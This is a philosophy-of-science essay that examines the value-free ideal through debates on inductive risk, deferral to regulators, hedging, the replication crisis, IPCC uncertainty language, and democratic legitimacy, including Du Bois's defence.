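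These measures reduce the problem but do not solve it. Longino's conditions do not determine when critics have been answered sufficiently, so a rich company can afford to keep asking for more. The company may also have helped to write the conventions. Openness works best when critics have roughly equal means to pursue their objections, but the cleaners, unlike the company, cannot afford to hire consultants.

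### Whether criticism replaces value freedom

Rolin (2021) calls Longino's norms a "social value management ideal" and distinguishes this from ideals for how individual scientists should behave. On this reading, a toxicologist may hold strong political values, and her community is responsible for keeping those values from distorting its conclusions. Koskinen describes the role of values in Longino's account as mostly instrumental, since people with different values are more likely to notice one another's mistakes.

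A defender of the value-free ideal could accept this much and treat such criticism as the best way to keep non-epistemic values out of scientists' conclusions. The disagreement is over value judgments that remain after criticism. Suppose toxicologists have heard everyone and corrected every mistake they could find, but still need a rule for how many false alarms to accept. They agree on one after public argument. For Wilholt, the rule contains a value judgment and is also part of what lets people rely on the field's results. The value-free ideal, as Douglas defines it, prohibits that judgment from influencing what toxicologists accept, however openly they reached it.

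Hoyningen-Huene tries to avoid the conflict by treating value freedom as only one possible means to objectivity, so each influence of values must be judged by its effects. He thinks concern about harm does not damage objectivity because it can only make scientists demand more evidence. Before the first atomic bomb test, for instance, physicists wanted far stronger assurance than usual that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. His general approach is sound, but concern about harm can also lower the standard of evidence. A toxicologist who fears missing a danger needs less evidence to call a solvent harmful.

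Longino's account replaces value freedom as a test of whether a community's results are objective, but it keeps part of the older ideal, because it still requires each member not to treat her values as evidence. Critics can correct a toxicologist only if she will change her mind when the evidence goes against her wishes, which is what Douglas means by detachment. If everyone in the field counted a growth as benign whenever they wanted the solvent being tested to be safe, more venues and more diverse participants would only produce more disagreement.

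## The case for aiming at value freedom anyway

Menon and Stegenga accept most of what critics say about the value-free ideal, including that science may never be free of non-epistemic values and might be worse if it were. They still defend the ideal because they think a goal can be worth pursuing even if reaching it is impossible or undesirable. For example, some ancient Indian texts describe the highest good as a state without desire, hope, pleasure or pain. Few people would want to reach that state, but someone who strives for it may gain self-control and enjoy the pleasures she has without chasing new ones. Menon and Stegenga conclude that scientists should "act as if science should be value-free". They agree with feminist critics that pretending science is already value-free protects whichever values are dominant, so they do not want scientists to pretend this.

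### Bifurcation points

On this account, values influence an inference if people with different values would draw incompatible conclusions from the same evidence. Menon and Stegenga call these places bifurcation points, and they measure progress toward value freedom by how many of these points scientists remove. They count only values that people actually hold, because someone could always invent values strange enough to change a conclusion. Conclusions that differ without conflicting don't count either. For example, an economist who measures absolute poverty and one who measures relative poverty disagree only if both claim to have measured poverty itself.

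For example, two toxicologists with thresholds of 10 and 90 percent for asserting harm will disagree about a chemical that is 30 percent likely to be harmful. If a larger study raises the probability to 95 percent, both will assert harm, and if it lowers the probability to 5 percent, neither will. They still have different values, but the difference no longer affects what they conclude. Menon and Stegenga call this "evidence strengthening."

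Scientists have other ways to remove bifurcation points. Random assignment and blinding take some decisions away from researchers who might favor one result. Critics with different values can expose a hidden assumption, so researchers can correct for it or state how the conclusion depends on it. Researchers can also report probabilities and let others decide whether to accept a hypothesis.

Menon and Stegenga think that feminist primatologists improved their field in this way, by using new values to expose the influence of old ones. They compare this to fighting fire with fire. Their description fits the better observation methods well. But by their definition, a value that everyone shares creates no bifurcation point, however much it distorts the results. A field could seem to approach value freedom by losing its dissenters. Menon and Stegenga would welcome more diverse critics to prevent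 this, but they would have to look for people whose values nobody in the field holds, rather than just count existing disagreements.

### Aiming beyond the attainable

Removing bifurcation points costs money, and it can conflict with research ethics or make a report too vague to use. Menon and Stegenga treat these problems as constraints and argue that scientists should remove every bifurcation point they can within them. They call the values that remain the "minimal value set".

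An obvious objection is that scientists should then aim for the minimal value set itself. Menon and Stegenga reply that nobody can identify it in advance. They imagine someone looking for treasure in a featureless desert. She knows only that it lies as close as she can get to a giant red rock, which is covered in snakes and surrounded by a crevasse. She does not want to reach the rock, but walking toward it is her best way to find the treasure. The minimal set also shrinks as methods improve. Before R. A. Fisher introduced randomization into experiments, some of the biases it prevents were hard even to conceive of. Scientists who had settled for the minimal set of their time might have had less reason to look for such a method.

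This is a good argument for continuing to improve methods, but scientists who aim directly at value freedom can also get stuck short of it. Menon and Stegenga admit that the order in which scientists adopt their strategies may affect how close they get to value freedom, and they assume that an ideal community has time to try every order. A real laboratory might spend its whole budget removing one disagreement and have none left for a more important one.

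### Values and the replication crisis

Sikorski argues that anyone who lets non-epistemic values influence hypothesis testing must also accept practices that nearly all scientists condemn. He imagines two scientists who test whether a new medical product is harmful and get the same inconclusive data. One grew up in a town with high unemployment and cares most about the jobs the product would create, so she demands strong evidence of harm. The other has a family history of serious illness and demands much less. They reach opposite conclusions, and Sikorski says Douglas's account gives no reason to criticize either, since each used her values only to decide how much evidence was enough.

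He points out that scientists can also make this decision by optional stopping, checking the results as they come in and ending the experiment when they look right. Suppose a researcher studies an effect that does not exist, tests her data at the 5 percent level after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result. Her chance of a false alarm is about 14 percent instead of 5. Sikorski thinks that such practices contribute to the replication crisis, the many failed replications in psychology and other fields. In a 2015 project, researchers repeated 100 psychology experiments and got statistically significant results in only 36 percent of them.

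Good motives do not make these practices safe. A jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes of defrauding investors in her blood-testing company, Theranos, where she had urged scientists to disregard unwelcome data points as outliers. Yet most of the jurors believed she mainly wanted to make medical diagnosis better and more widely available.

Sikorski's argument proves less than he claims. Critics of the value-free ideal can condemn optional stopping without contradicting themselves, because a researcher who stops collecting data when she likes the result and still reports a 5 percent error rate has misled her readers, while one who openly adopts a looser standard has not. Sikorski's example also differs from most failed replications in psychology. His two scientists have the same data and disagree only about what to conclude from it, whereas in the failed replications the new data usually looked different.

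His argument is stronger for choices that readers cannot easily evaluate. Industry-funded studies of the chemical bisphenol A tended to use a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to it. None of the industry-funded studies found harm, while 90 percent of government-funded studies did. Douglas could condemn scientists who chose those rats because they wanted the chemical to look safe, but readers of a paper cannot see why its authors chose a strain. A rule that researchers must use sensitive animals prevents the error whatever their motives are.

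Sikorski concedes that values shared by all scientists would not harm replication, though they would be harder to detect, as Harding also observed.

### Whether "value-laden" means "biased"

Robert Hudson had already argued in 2021 that rejecting the value-free ideal would make the replication crisis worse. Sikorski reports that Hudson blamed value-laden science for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print some kinds of results and not others. Heather Douglas and Kevin Elliott replied in 2022 that Hudson had confused "value-laden" with "biased", when neither implies the other. They also said that values had helped remove bias in many well-known cases. According to Brown, who sides with them, Hudson answered by insisting that values inevitably lead to bias.

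Douglas and Elliott are right that there can be bias without values, since a badly calibrated scale makes every measurement too high whatever anyone wants. Some value-laden judgments are also free of bias, but others are not. If a toxicologist says that harm is 30 percent probable and that she considers this enough for a warning, her concern for public health has not distorted the probability. But if a pathologist calls every doubtful growth malignant to protect the public, and some of those growths are benign, her count will be too high on average, which is what statisticians mean by bias. Readers can correct for this only if they know her policy. Hudson's objection is therefore much stronger against letting values affect how scientists classify data than against letting them affect the final verdict.

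### Seventy-one teams and one hypothesis

These arguments assume that values can change what researchers find, and an experiment on social scientists offers some evidence of how much. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues gave 158 researchers in 71 teams the same survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Each team first reproduced an earlier study that had found no effect, then chose its own analysis. Their 1,253 statistical models gave estimates ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. No two teams made all the same major decisions or got the same set of numbers, and Breznau and colleagues concluded that the researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences.

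Before the analysis began, the researchers said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, used these answers to classify 31 teams as pro-immigration and nine as anti-immigration, with the rest in between. A positive estimate means immigration increases support for social programs.

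| | Anti-immigration teams | Moderate teams | Pro-immigration teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | −0.019 | −0.008 | 0.014 |
| Average score from other participants for research design | 0.03 | 0.35 | −0.33 |

The raw difference between the two extreme groups is only 0.033. It grows to a statistically significant 0.085 when Borjas and Breznau adjust for the teams' academic disciplines, experience, skills and size. This is equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of the adjusted estimates. They attribute about two-thirds of the adjusted difference to combinations of five choices, such as whether a team measured immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by yearly arrivals. They think ideology affects the results through such choices, and that the 2022 study missed the effect because it adjusted for them.

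Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) soon challenged this finding in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They argue that a coding error effectively excluded four teams with 80 estimates that contradict the hypothesis. If only one team has a particular mix of disciplines, adjusting for that mix fully accounts for the team's average result, leaving no difference that ideology could explain. The effect of ideology was no longer significant when Auspurg and Brüderl restored the four teams, and it was also indistinguishable from zero when they used the 2022 study's own methods. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* quotes their finding that ideology made no significant difference in 81 of 84 versions of the analysis.

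Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that there was a coding error and stand by their conclusions. In a preprint of the reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) add that their critics have checked more than ten studies and found every one fragile, which they take as a sign of bias. That charge does not affect whether the four teams belong in the comparison. Borjas and Breznau had also run 883 versions of their own analysis and found an effect in 88 percent of them, using a looser 10 percent significance level. The two pairs of researchers got opposite results from the same data, as the original teams had.

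An effect that depends on how to classify four teams is weak evidence, particularly when only nine teams opposed immigration. Borjas and Breznau call their analysis exploratory and acknowledge that some participants may have hidden their opposition to immigration. It is also unclear which result a supporter of immigration would want. Borjas and Breznau treat support for social programs as a sign of social cohesion, but a commenter on the blog post points out that some libertarians favor immigration partly because it might reduce such support.

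The original finding, that researchers can get very different results from the same data, does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. Even in Borjas and Breznau's main comparison of the three groups, ideology, discipline, skills, experience and team size together explain only about 7 percent of the variation in the estimates. Removing political values from this research would probably have left most of the disagreement. Researchers could do more to reduce that disagreement by publishing the results of many reasonable analyses together, which would also make any effect of ideology easier to see.

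Even a larger and better-established effect would not show that the value-free ideal is correct. The experiment did not test the use of values that Douglas defends, because nobody asked the teams to consider what harm a mistaken estimate might do. Douglas would also object to a team that chose its methods to get the answer it wanted. Other participants gave the moderate teams' designs the highest scores, but nobody knows the true effect of immigration in these data, so the experiment cannot show that those teams came closer to it.

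### Brown's replies

Brown accuses Menon and Stegenga of choosing examples in which values harmed science, such as Lysenko's genetics in the Soviet Union, and refusing to count those in which values helped. This is a fair criticism of their claim that values generally make science less reliable, since a few famous failures cannot establish that. It is less effective against some of Sikorski's evidence. He cites a 2023 study that systematically compared drug trials funded by the manufacturer with other trials of the same drugs, and found that the manufacturers' trials were more likely to show that the drugs worked. But the study concerns commercial interests, which Brown and Douglas do not want to influence results either. It shows little about what would happen if scientists set their standards out of concern for public health.

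Brown's second reply is that scientists need values to decide when to minimize values. Someone has to judge whether another study is worth the money or the delay, and the answer may differ from case to case. Menon and Stegenga answer that such judgments determine what evidence scientists collect and how precisely they report it, but not which conclusion follows. Before seeing any data, two groups could disagree about how precise a report must be to be useful, so their disagreement is not about what the data show.

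The answer works for decisions about what to study next. A health agency that refuses to pay for another rat experiment has made a value judgment, but it has not decided whether the chemical is harmful. The answer fails when the money runs out with the probability of harm still at 30 percent and the toxicologists have to give a verdict. Their values will then determine what they conclude, and Menon and Stegenga admit that some values in the minimal set may be decisive. Their ideal does not help the toxicologists choose between the two verdicts in such cases, and the argument from inductive risk depends on these cases.

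Brown concludes that Menon and Stegenga are really explaining how to manage values in science. That description is reasonable, but their advice still differs from Douglas's in practice. Douglas would have the pathologists who read the dioxin slides consider the harm of each kind of error when deciding how to classify doubtful growths. Menon and Stegenga would have them first look for a description of the slides they could all agree on. The pathologists might, for example, report the doubtful growths separately and give the tumor rate with and without them. A regulator could then see how much the rate depended on the classification, but would still need to choose which rate to use before setting a limit.

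## Whether scientists can leave the value judgments to others

A regulator who has to choose between two tumor rates makes the value judgment that the argument from inductive risk assigns to scientists. Many defenders of the value-free ideal think the regulator should always make that judgment. They recommend that scientists either defer, by reporting probabilities and leaving the verdict to the people who use the results, or hedge their claims.

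### One hypothesis with many uses

Jeffrey gave the classic argument for deferral in 1956. He agreed with Rudner that anyone who accepts a hypothesis has to consider how bad it would be to be wrong, and he concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it 99 percent probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. A veterinarian might consider this good enough for inoculating pet monkeys, while a physician would want far more assurance before giving the vaccine to children. The hypothesis that the batch is safe does not specify who will receive it, so a scientist cannot serve both of them by accepting or rejecting it once and for all. Always using the strictest standard would be too strict for the monkeys. If the scientist instead reports the 99 percent probability, each can make a suitable decision.

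Jeffrey also denied that people must accept a hypothesis before they can act. A skater who thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break can weigh the enjoyment of skating against the harm of falling in, and step onto the ice without accepting that it is thick enough.

Jeffrey acknowledged that his proposal looks little like ordinary science, since textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws, with no probabilities attached. His argument is also not quite a defense of value freedom. He allowed that a scientist could instead decide separately whether the vaccine was safe enough for each use, which would require her to weigh the consequences for children and for monkeys. Brown notes that Harvard and Winsberg deny that Jeffrey accepted the value-free ideal.

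### Belief and action

The philosopher Isaac Levi answered Rudner differently in 1960. He thought that scientists do accept hypotheses, but that accepting one means coming to believe it, not deciding to act on it. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) revive his claim in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* that Rudner tacitly assumed that to accept a hypothesis as true is to choose to act on it for some particular purpose. If that assumption is false, the harm a bad action would do does not determine how much evidence a belief requires.

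A scientist still has to decide how cautious to be. Levi thought the standards of the scientist's profession could settle this. In 2012, for example, physicists announced the discovery of the Higgs boson only when their signal was so strong that chance alone would produce one like it about once in 3.5 million tries. A false announcement would have led other physicists to study a particle that did not exist, though it would not have injured anyone.

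Carl Hempel argued that how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis does not depend on anyone's values, but a rule for accepting hypotheses does. He thought that in basic research the relevant values were epistemic, such as the wish for a reliable and comprehensive body of theory. On his view, a toxicologist who advises a regulator could keep moral values out of her assessment of the evidence, but not out of a decision to accept or reject a hypothesis.

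Levi's distinction is harder to maintain once a scientist publishes. Brown points out that scientific results circulate as public assertions rather than private beliefs, and that asserting is an action. Uygun Tunç and Tunç answer that speech and conduct carry different responsibilities. A scientist who publishes must be honest about her methods and claim no more than they support, while the officials who act on her report must weigh the social costs. This is reasonable if she also states how uncertain she is. But an engineer who says only that a bridge is safe, when she thinks it has a 5 percent chance of collapsing, cannot excuse herself by saying that she only spoke. In research that people will act on, Levi's defense works only if scientists report their uncertainty, so it depends on deferral.

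### Hedging and useful advice

Gregor Betz argued in 2013 that scientists can weaken a risky claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. A toxicologist who is unsure whether a solvent causes cancer in workers can say that it caused tumors in rats at high doses and that she cannot rule out an effect at the doses workers breathe. Betz also thought that democracy requires scientists to hedge like this, but hedging could work whether or not he is right.

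Someone has to decide how much doubt is reasonable, which seems to raise Rudner's problem again. But people treat some claims as certain for all practical purposes. Betz's example is the claim that coal burns. Douglas agrees that scientists may ignore the consequences of error when they are practically certain.

The more serious worry is that very safe claims may be useless. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, observe that the more reliable scientists want their claims to be, the less informative those claims will be. Elliott has argued that scientists should not withhold a judgment that decision-makers need. According to Brown, the philosopher Mathias Frisch adds that scientists can violate this rule by committing only to a heavily hedged version of a claim. Brown concludes that scientists need non-epistemic values to decide how much to hedge.

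A report without a verdict can still be useful. A regulator who will restrict a solvent when the probability of harm is above 0.1 knows to restrict it if toxicologists put that probability between 0.2 and 0.4. If they widen the range to between 0.02 and 0.6, to be almost sure it contains the right figure, she no longer knows what to do. Defenders can reply, as Menon and Stegenga do about precision in general, that choosing how wide a range to report is part of choosing the question. This reply is fair if the regulator says beforehand how sure she wants to be, but less convincing if the toxicologists choose the width after seeing the results, when they can predict how it will affect her decision.

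### Probabilities about probabilities

Rudner argued against deferral in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, on the grounds that reporting a probability means accepting a hypothesis about it. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted Rudner's argument among the weightiest objections to his own view. He said that such difficulties might be fatal to his view, but would not show that scientists should accept hypotheses. Daniel Steel calls the problem second-order uncertainty.

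Suppose toxicologists want to know whether a solvent harms workers at the concentration they now breathe. Two models of how risk changes with dose fit the rat data about equally well. The threshold model, which assumes there is a safe dose, gives a probability of harm of 0.05. The linear model, which assumes there is none, gives 0.2. The regulator considers it nine times as bad to leave a harmful solvent unrestricted as to restrict a harmless one, so she restricts a solvent when the probability of harm is above 0.1. If the two errors count as losses of 9 and 1, then under the threshold model the expected loss is 0.45 if she leaves the solvent unrestricted and 0.95 if she restricts it. Under the linear model, the expected losses are 1.8 and 0.8.

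| | Threshold model | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Expected loss if she restricts the solvent | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Expected loss if she does not | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| Better choice | Leave it unrestricted | Restrict it |

A toxicologist who reports only one of these probabilities has in effect made the regulator's decision. She could instead report both, and say how probable she thinks it is that the linear model is the right one to use. If that probability is w, the overall probability of harm is

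0.05(1 − w) + 0.2w = 0.05 + 0.15w,

which is above 0.1 when w is above one-third. The costs explain why w need not reach one-half. Relying on the threshold model when the linear one is right adds 1.0 to the expected loss, while the opposite mistake adds only 0.5. Rudner's problem has thus returned one level up, because how much evidence the regulator needs for a model depends on the cost of choosing the wrong one.

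So far, the toxicologist can still leave the value judgments to the regulator. If she thinks that w is about one-half, she can say so, and the regulator can calculate an overall probability of 0.125. If she can say only that w is between 0.2 and 0.5, the overall probability is between 0.08 and 0.125. The regulator can then apply her own rule, such as restricting a solvent whenever part of the range is above 0.1. The toxicologist has made no moral judgment in either case.

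But she has decided which models to include. A third model, in which low doses are more dangerous than the linear model implies, might give a probability of 0.4. If she considers it too far-fetched to mention, she has treated it as false on the regulator's behalf, and the regulator, who has never heard of the model, cannot correct for its omission.

The philosopher Tobias Henschen argued in 2021 that the regress of probabilities about probabilities is harmless because it soon ends. Uygun Tunç and Tunç agree, saying that researchers in a well-run experiment can put fairly precise bounds on the risk of random error without adding further layers of probability. Brown objects that Henschen overlooks the choice between models and methods, which can yield different probabilities. Henschen is probably right that an endless regress seldom matters in practice, but the solvent example needs only two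 layers.

Henschen also suggests that if scientists accept a hypothesis, they should do so only hypothetically, by stating its probability and the harms and benefits of relying on it. A toxicologist who used the linear model could advise restricting the solvent if missing a real harm is more than 4 times as bad as a false alarm. With the threshold model, the figure would be 19. This is a good way to report a probability to people with different values. Brown answers that the toxicologist would still have to make choices under uncertainty about what to assert and how informative to be. One such choice, which model to use, changes the figure from 4 to 19.

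### Choices made before the final report

Joyce Havstad and Brown argued in 2017 that the choices scientists make during research are too numerous and too complicated to leave entirely to others. Pathologists can report doubtful growths on liver slides separately, but researchers also choose the animals, the doses, the length of the study and the statistical methods. Ten such choices with two reasonable options each give 1,024 possible versions of a study, and no regulator could compare them all even if someone could pay to run them.

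Henschen replies that regulators need only the final probability, because it includes the accumulated uncertainty from each step. Brown says that this confuses uncertainty with inductive risk, which also depends on the consequences of error, and that an early choice may have different consequences from the final verdict. For example, other researchers might use the same liver slides to study a different chemical. Brown is right about the difference, but this example partly supports Jeffrey. If people will use the slides for several purposes, the pathologists have even more reason not to choose a policy on doubtful growths that suits only one of them.

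In practice, nobody knows exactly how to add up all the uncertainty. Hicks and colleagues support the suggestion that risk analysts use several models and test how sensitive the results are to their assumptions. But they point out that analysts still have to decide which models to use, how many, and which data to count as evidence, and that no formal rule settles all of these choices.

Value judgments are especially hard to leave to others in climate modeling. Justin Biddle and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that modelers' past priorities affect the probabilities they report now. Research groups develop a climate model over decades, adding and adjusting components for clouds, oceans and ice. They cannot get everything right at once, so they concentrate on what they consider most important, such as global temperature. Later choices depend on earlier ones, and nobody remembers them all. When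 scientists use several of these models to estimate the probability of a regional drought, their estimate depends partly on what earlier modelers considered important. The scientists cannot hand those judgments over to a policymaker because they cannot list them.

Modelers' values can affect a prediction without pushing it in a direction they favor. A group that cares most about temperature may predict rainfall less accurately, but not systematically too high or too low. It can allow for this by reporting a range. In *Inductive risk* (2022), Dressel cites Wendy Parker's point that scientists must know a great deal to justify a probability of 0.38 instead of 0.37. A range can allow for many small choices without anyone tracing each one. But the modelers must still judge how wide to make it, and models that share parts of their history may all be wrong in the same way.

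### The IPCC's uncertainty language

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors assess climate research for governments, has one of the most elaborate systems of deferral in science. The authors call an outcome "likely" if they judge it at least 66 percent probable, "very likely" at 90 percent or more and "virtually certain" at 99 percent or more. They also rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on the evidence for it and how far the evidence and experts agree. In effect, they end Rudner's regress at the confidence rating.

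In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change wrote that if emissions were very high, sea level would likely rise by 0.63 to 1.01 meters by 2100. It added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 meters, because the behavior of ice sheets is so uncertain. A town that wants to build a beach parking lot can use the likely range, while the designers of a nuclear power station can prepare for 2 meters. Jeffrey wanted his veterinarian and physician to be able to make their own decisions in the same way.

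The 2007 report was a harder case. It projected a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 meters by the 2090s, but left out possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow on the grounds that the published research gave no basis for a number. The report disclosed this omission, so it was properly hedged. Even so, a planner who took 0.59 meters as the worst case would have been badly misled. The scientists had to choose between an incomplete figure and a poorly supported one, and each could do harm in a different way.

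Deferral also depends on how readers interpret statements of probability. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues reported in 2009 that people often took "very likely" to mean well below 90 percent, and that printing the numbers beside the words helped. Such misreadings are easier to fix than the problem of choosing what to include. Ottmar Edenhofer, a former co-chair of the IPCC's working group on mitigation, and Martin Kowarsch have proposed that scientists map out policies for people with different values and leave the choice to governments. Dressel favors using such scenarios where possible, but notes that defining them also involves inductive risk.

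### Two recent defenses

Dressel asks whether Rudner's argument would apply even to a perfect scientist, who knows all the available evidence, reasons without bias and puts the advancement of science first. To decide whether to use a certain model, for example, she would calculate the expected value of each option, giving a weight of T to its benefits for science and 1 − T to its other effects. She can leave moral values out by setting T at 1. But if both options are equally good for science, Dressel thinks she should choose the one that does more good elsewhere, since this does not hold science back. Such ties may be fairly common in young fields, or where scientists can state probabilities only as ranges.

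Brown replies that this is not a defense of the ideal, because Dressel shows at most that scientists can be value-free and admits that they sometimes should not be. Dressel says that the perfect scientist should never sacrifice scientific benefits to moral ones, but this follows from his assumption that she puts science first, whereas a toxicologist at a health agency also has a duty to protect workers. If two dose-response models are tied and the toxicologist can report the results of both, she does not have to use moral values to choose between them.

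Uygun Tunç and Tunç argue, more ambitiously, that scientists can set their standards of evidence without moral values and without being arbitrary. They point out that researchers in a field apply the same significance level to feminist and antifeminist hypotheses. They attribute differences between fields to differences in sample size and in the proportion of hypotheses that are true. In their view, scientists seek the best balance between making discoveries and avoiding errors, which is an epistemic goal, and a shared standard lets them compare studies. They add that a significant result establishes only a pattern in the data, and that scientists need other kinds of evidence before concluding, for example, that smoking causes cancer.

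A hypothetical example supports Wilholt's view that no balance between errors is neutral. Suppose researchers test 1,000 chemicals, of which 100 are harmful, and their experiments detect 80 percent of the harmful ones at the 5 percent significance level. They will find 80 harmful chemicals and raise 45 false alarms. At the 1 percent level, the same experiments would find about 59 harmful chemicals and raise 9 false alarms. The sample size and the proportion of harmful chemicals help determine these figures, but they don't determine whether avoiding 36 false alarms is worth missing about 21 more harmful chemicals.

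Physicists might settle such a trade-off by asking which balance would help their research most. Toxicologists can do the same, but people may go on breathing the 21 chemicals. Uygun Tunç and Tunç can reply that regulators need not treat a nonsignificant result as proof of safety, and that officials sometimes act on weak evidence when they have good reason to. This is true, but regulators can do so sensibly only if toxicologists report how many harmful chemicals their methods are likely to miss. This defense, like Levi's, depends on how much of their uncertainty scientists can pass on.

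### What would settle the question

Part of the dispute can be tested by experiment. Researchers could give the same slides and dose data to groups of toxicologists with opposing views on regulation, and ask each group for a range of probabilities instead of a verdict. Deferral would work for that kind of study if the ranges largely agreed and were narrow enough for regulators to use. If the groups disagreed, or agreed only because their ranges were too wide to be useful, Brown would be right about it. The widely differing estimates from the 71 teams that studied immigration suggest that honest ranges might have to be wide. In a second experiment, researchers could give some regulators a verdict and others the probabilities, then compare how well their decisions matched the priorities they had stated beforehand.

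Experiments cannot settle whether scientists can decide which possibilities to leave out without considering how harmful a mistake would be. A defender of the ideal needs a rule for leaving possibilities out that does not depend on the scientists' moral values. A rule of mentioning only the models with at least a 1 percent chance of being right might be excessive for belt buckles, but it would be reckless for a bomb that could ignite the atmosphere. The defender's best option is to let the people who will use the results set the cutoff. Toxicologists would then have to consult regulators before choosing their models, and again whenever an unexpected choice came up.

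## Whether value freedom protects public trust and democracy

When toxicologists decide for themselves which models to mention, they influence laws that bind people who never elected them. Some defenders of the value-free ideal consider this influence the best reason to keep it. Others warn that people will stop believing scientists who let moral or political aims into their reasoning. These arguments are independent, because the public could trust scientists who have too much power, or stop trusting scientists who have done nothing undemocratic.

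### The argument from legitimacy

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) derives the ideal directly from democratic principles. Scientific findings inform political decisions, so if moral judgments shape the findings, a few experts help to set goals that only elected institutions should set. Betz makes a similar point about private life. A patient who agrees to an operation because researchers call it "safe" loses some of her autonomy if "safe" reflects the researchers' view of acceptable risk rather than her own.

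The philosopher Greg Lusk stated the political argument more exactly in 2021. Leaving out minor steps, it runs as follows:

1. No set of non-epistemic values should have an undue influence on coercive democratic decisions.
2. If non-epistemic values play a role in the empirical justification of such decisions, they have an undue influence.
3. Non-epistemic values should therefore play no role in that justification.

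Suppose the law requires a ministry to ban any solvent that causes cancer, and voters have elected a government that considers a needless ban exactly as bad as a missed carcinogen. Toxicologists who shared that view would call a solvent carcinogenic only if the probability that it causes cancer was above 0.5. But these toxicologists think a missed carcinogen is nine times as bad as a needless ban, so they use a threshold of 0.1. They put the probability for one solvent at 0.3 and announce that it causes cancer, and the ministry bans it. The government would not have banned the solvent on the same evidence, and it may never find out that the ban resulted from the toxicologists' choice of threshold.

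Lusk rejects the second premise. He thinks institutions for public deliberation can produce sets of values that scientists may properly use in their methods. If parliament had told the toxicologists to treat a miss as nine times as bad, they would have been carrying out its wishes by using 0.1, so their influence would not have been undue. This refutes the premise as it stands. But nobody consults the public about most research, and in those cases the argument still counts against scientists who rely on their own values.

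Brown also doubts the first premise, because democracy rests on political values and the majority's values properly affect policy. But the premise prohibits only undue influence, so it already allows for this. His better objection is that people who make the legitimacy argument usually do not refute the argument from inductive risk. Toxicologists who are not allowed to use their own standard of evidence still need one. Unless they can defer every value judgment to the government, they can learn from the legitimacy argument whose values to avoid, but not how to proceed.

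Lusk defended the first premise by saying that a democratic state should be neutral among its citizens' values. Hicks (2023) replies that neutrality is a reason to exclude controversial values, whether or not they are epistemic. His example is Strengthening Transparency in Regulatory Science, a rule that the EPA adopted very briefly under the first Trump administration. It restricted the agency's use of studies whose data were not open. Supporters said this would make the science more reliable and reduce false positives. The agency received about a million comments, most of them sharply negative, and many people complained that the rule would delay measures to protect health and the environment. Hicks concludes that the epistemic value was the controversial one.

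People who comment on regulations choose to do so, so even a million comments are poor evidence of what the public thinks. Nearly everyone also favors protecting health in the abstract, and people disagree only about how much to give up for it. But the example shows that a demand for greater reliability is not necessarily neutral. If an agency sets aside studies that would have revealed real dangers, it will miss more of those dangers, whatever its reasons.

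The ideal can also protect experts from being questioned by voters. Hicks (2023), in *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal*, argues that it helped supporters of expert management in the US government present their decisions as rational science, separate from emotional politics. This is a serious criticism of officials who claim a neutrality they lack, but it is less damaging to Betz. He wants scientists to state their uncertainties openly, which would give voters more to question.

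Hilligardt and Wilholt, in *Science and Democracy*, instead conclude from democratic principles that science must be independent of political power. Citizens cannot pursue their interests through politics unless they know how laws are likely to affect them, and governments have strong incentives to manipulate that knowledge. The German liberal Julius Fröbel wrote in 1846 that majorities should rule over ends, while "freedom and anarchy" should rule in theory. Such independence is not the same as value freedom. A toxicologist can give extra weight to public health and still be independent of the government, while one who considers only epistemic values may work for an agency that suppresses her results.

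Hilligardt and Wilholt also report Ahmad Elabbar's argument that a uniform evidential standard can be unjust. Climate scientists have far less data on the global South than on the North. If the IPCC requires the same strength of evidence everywhere, it will leave out more of what poorer countries need to know. Elabbar thinks justice can therefore require different thresholds for different regions. That seems reasonable as long as the IPCC says which findings met only a lower threshold, because otherwise a planner in a poor country would not know that her figures were less secure.

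### Du Bois on science and reform

The American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois wanted research on the lives of Black Americans to help end the injustices they suffered, but he insisted that researchers should seek only the truth. Bright (2017) reconstructs his reasons in *Du Bois’ Democratic Defence of the Value Free Ideal*. Du Bois distinguished the mediate aim of science, which is to guide social reform, from its immediate aim, which is to discover truth. He thought that researchers who made reform their immediate aim would neither achieve reform nor discover the truth.

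Du Bois defended value freedom partly to protect public trust. In 1898 he expected Southerners of both races to suspect that any study of Black life concealed a political scheme, such as deporting Black people to Africa. Researchers needed people's trust to carry out the study, and they needed it afterwards because politicians in a democracy can't act on findings that voters refuse to believe.

Du Bois applied the rule to his allies too. He sympathized with Black historians who answered racist accounts of Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War, but he said they suffered from a natural wish to prove a case. He also thought scholars with political motives did worse work. Bright thinks later philosophers such as Longino have discredited this general claim, but the argument from trust does not depend on it. Even if a variety of values makes science more accurate, the extra accuracy will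 not help reformers if the public ignores the results.

A scientist could try to get around this by using her values in secret. Du Bois answered that the truth would eventually come out and destroy the trust she had tried to protect. Bright finds a further reply in Du Bois's defense of democracy. Du Bois thought that democracies decide well when they draw on the experience of many well-informed people, and he supported votes for women partly because no man could know what women wanted as well as they did. A scientist who chooses which hypothesis to report by her own estimate of the consequences replaces many people's judgment with her own. This argument is stronger than the one from trust because it does not depend on what the public thinks of scientists, though it does assume that scientists can pass on their uncertainty.

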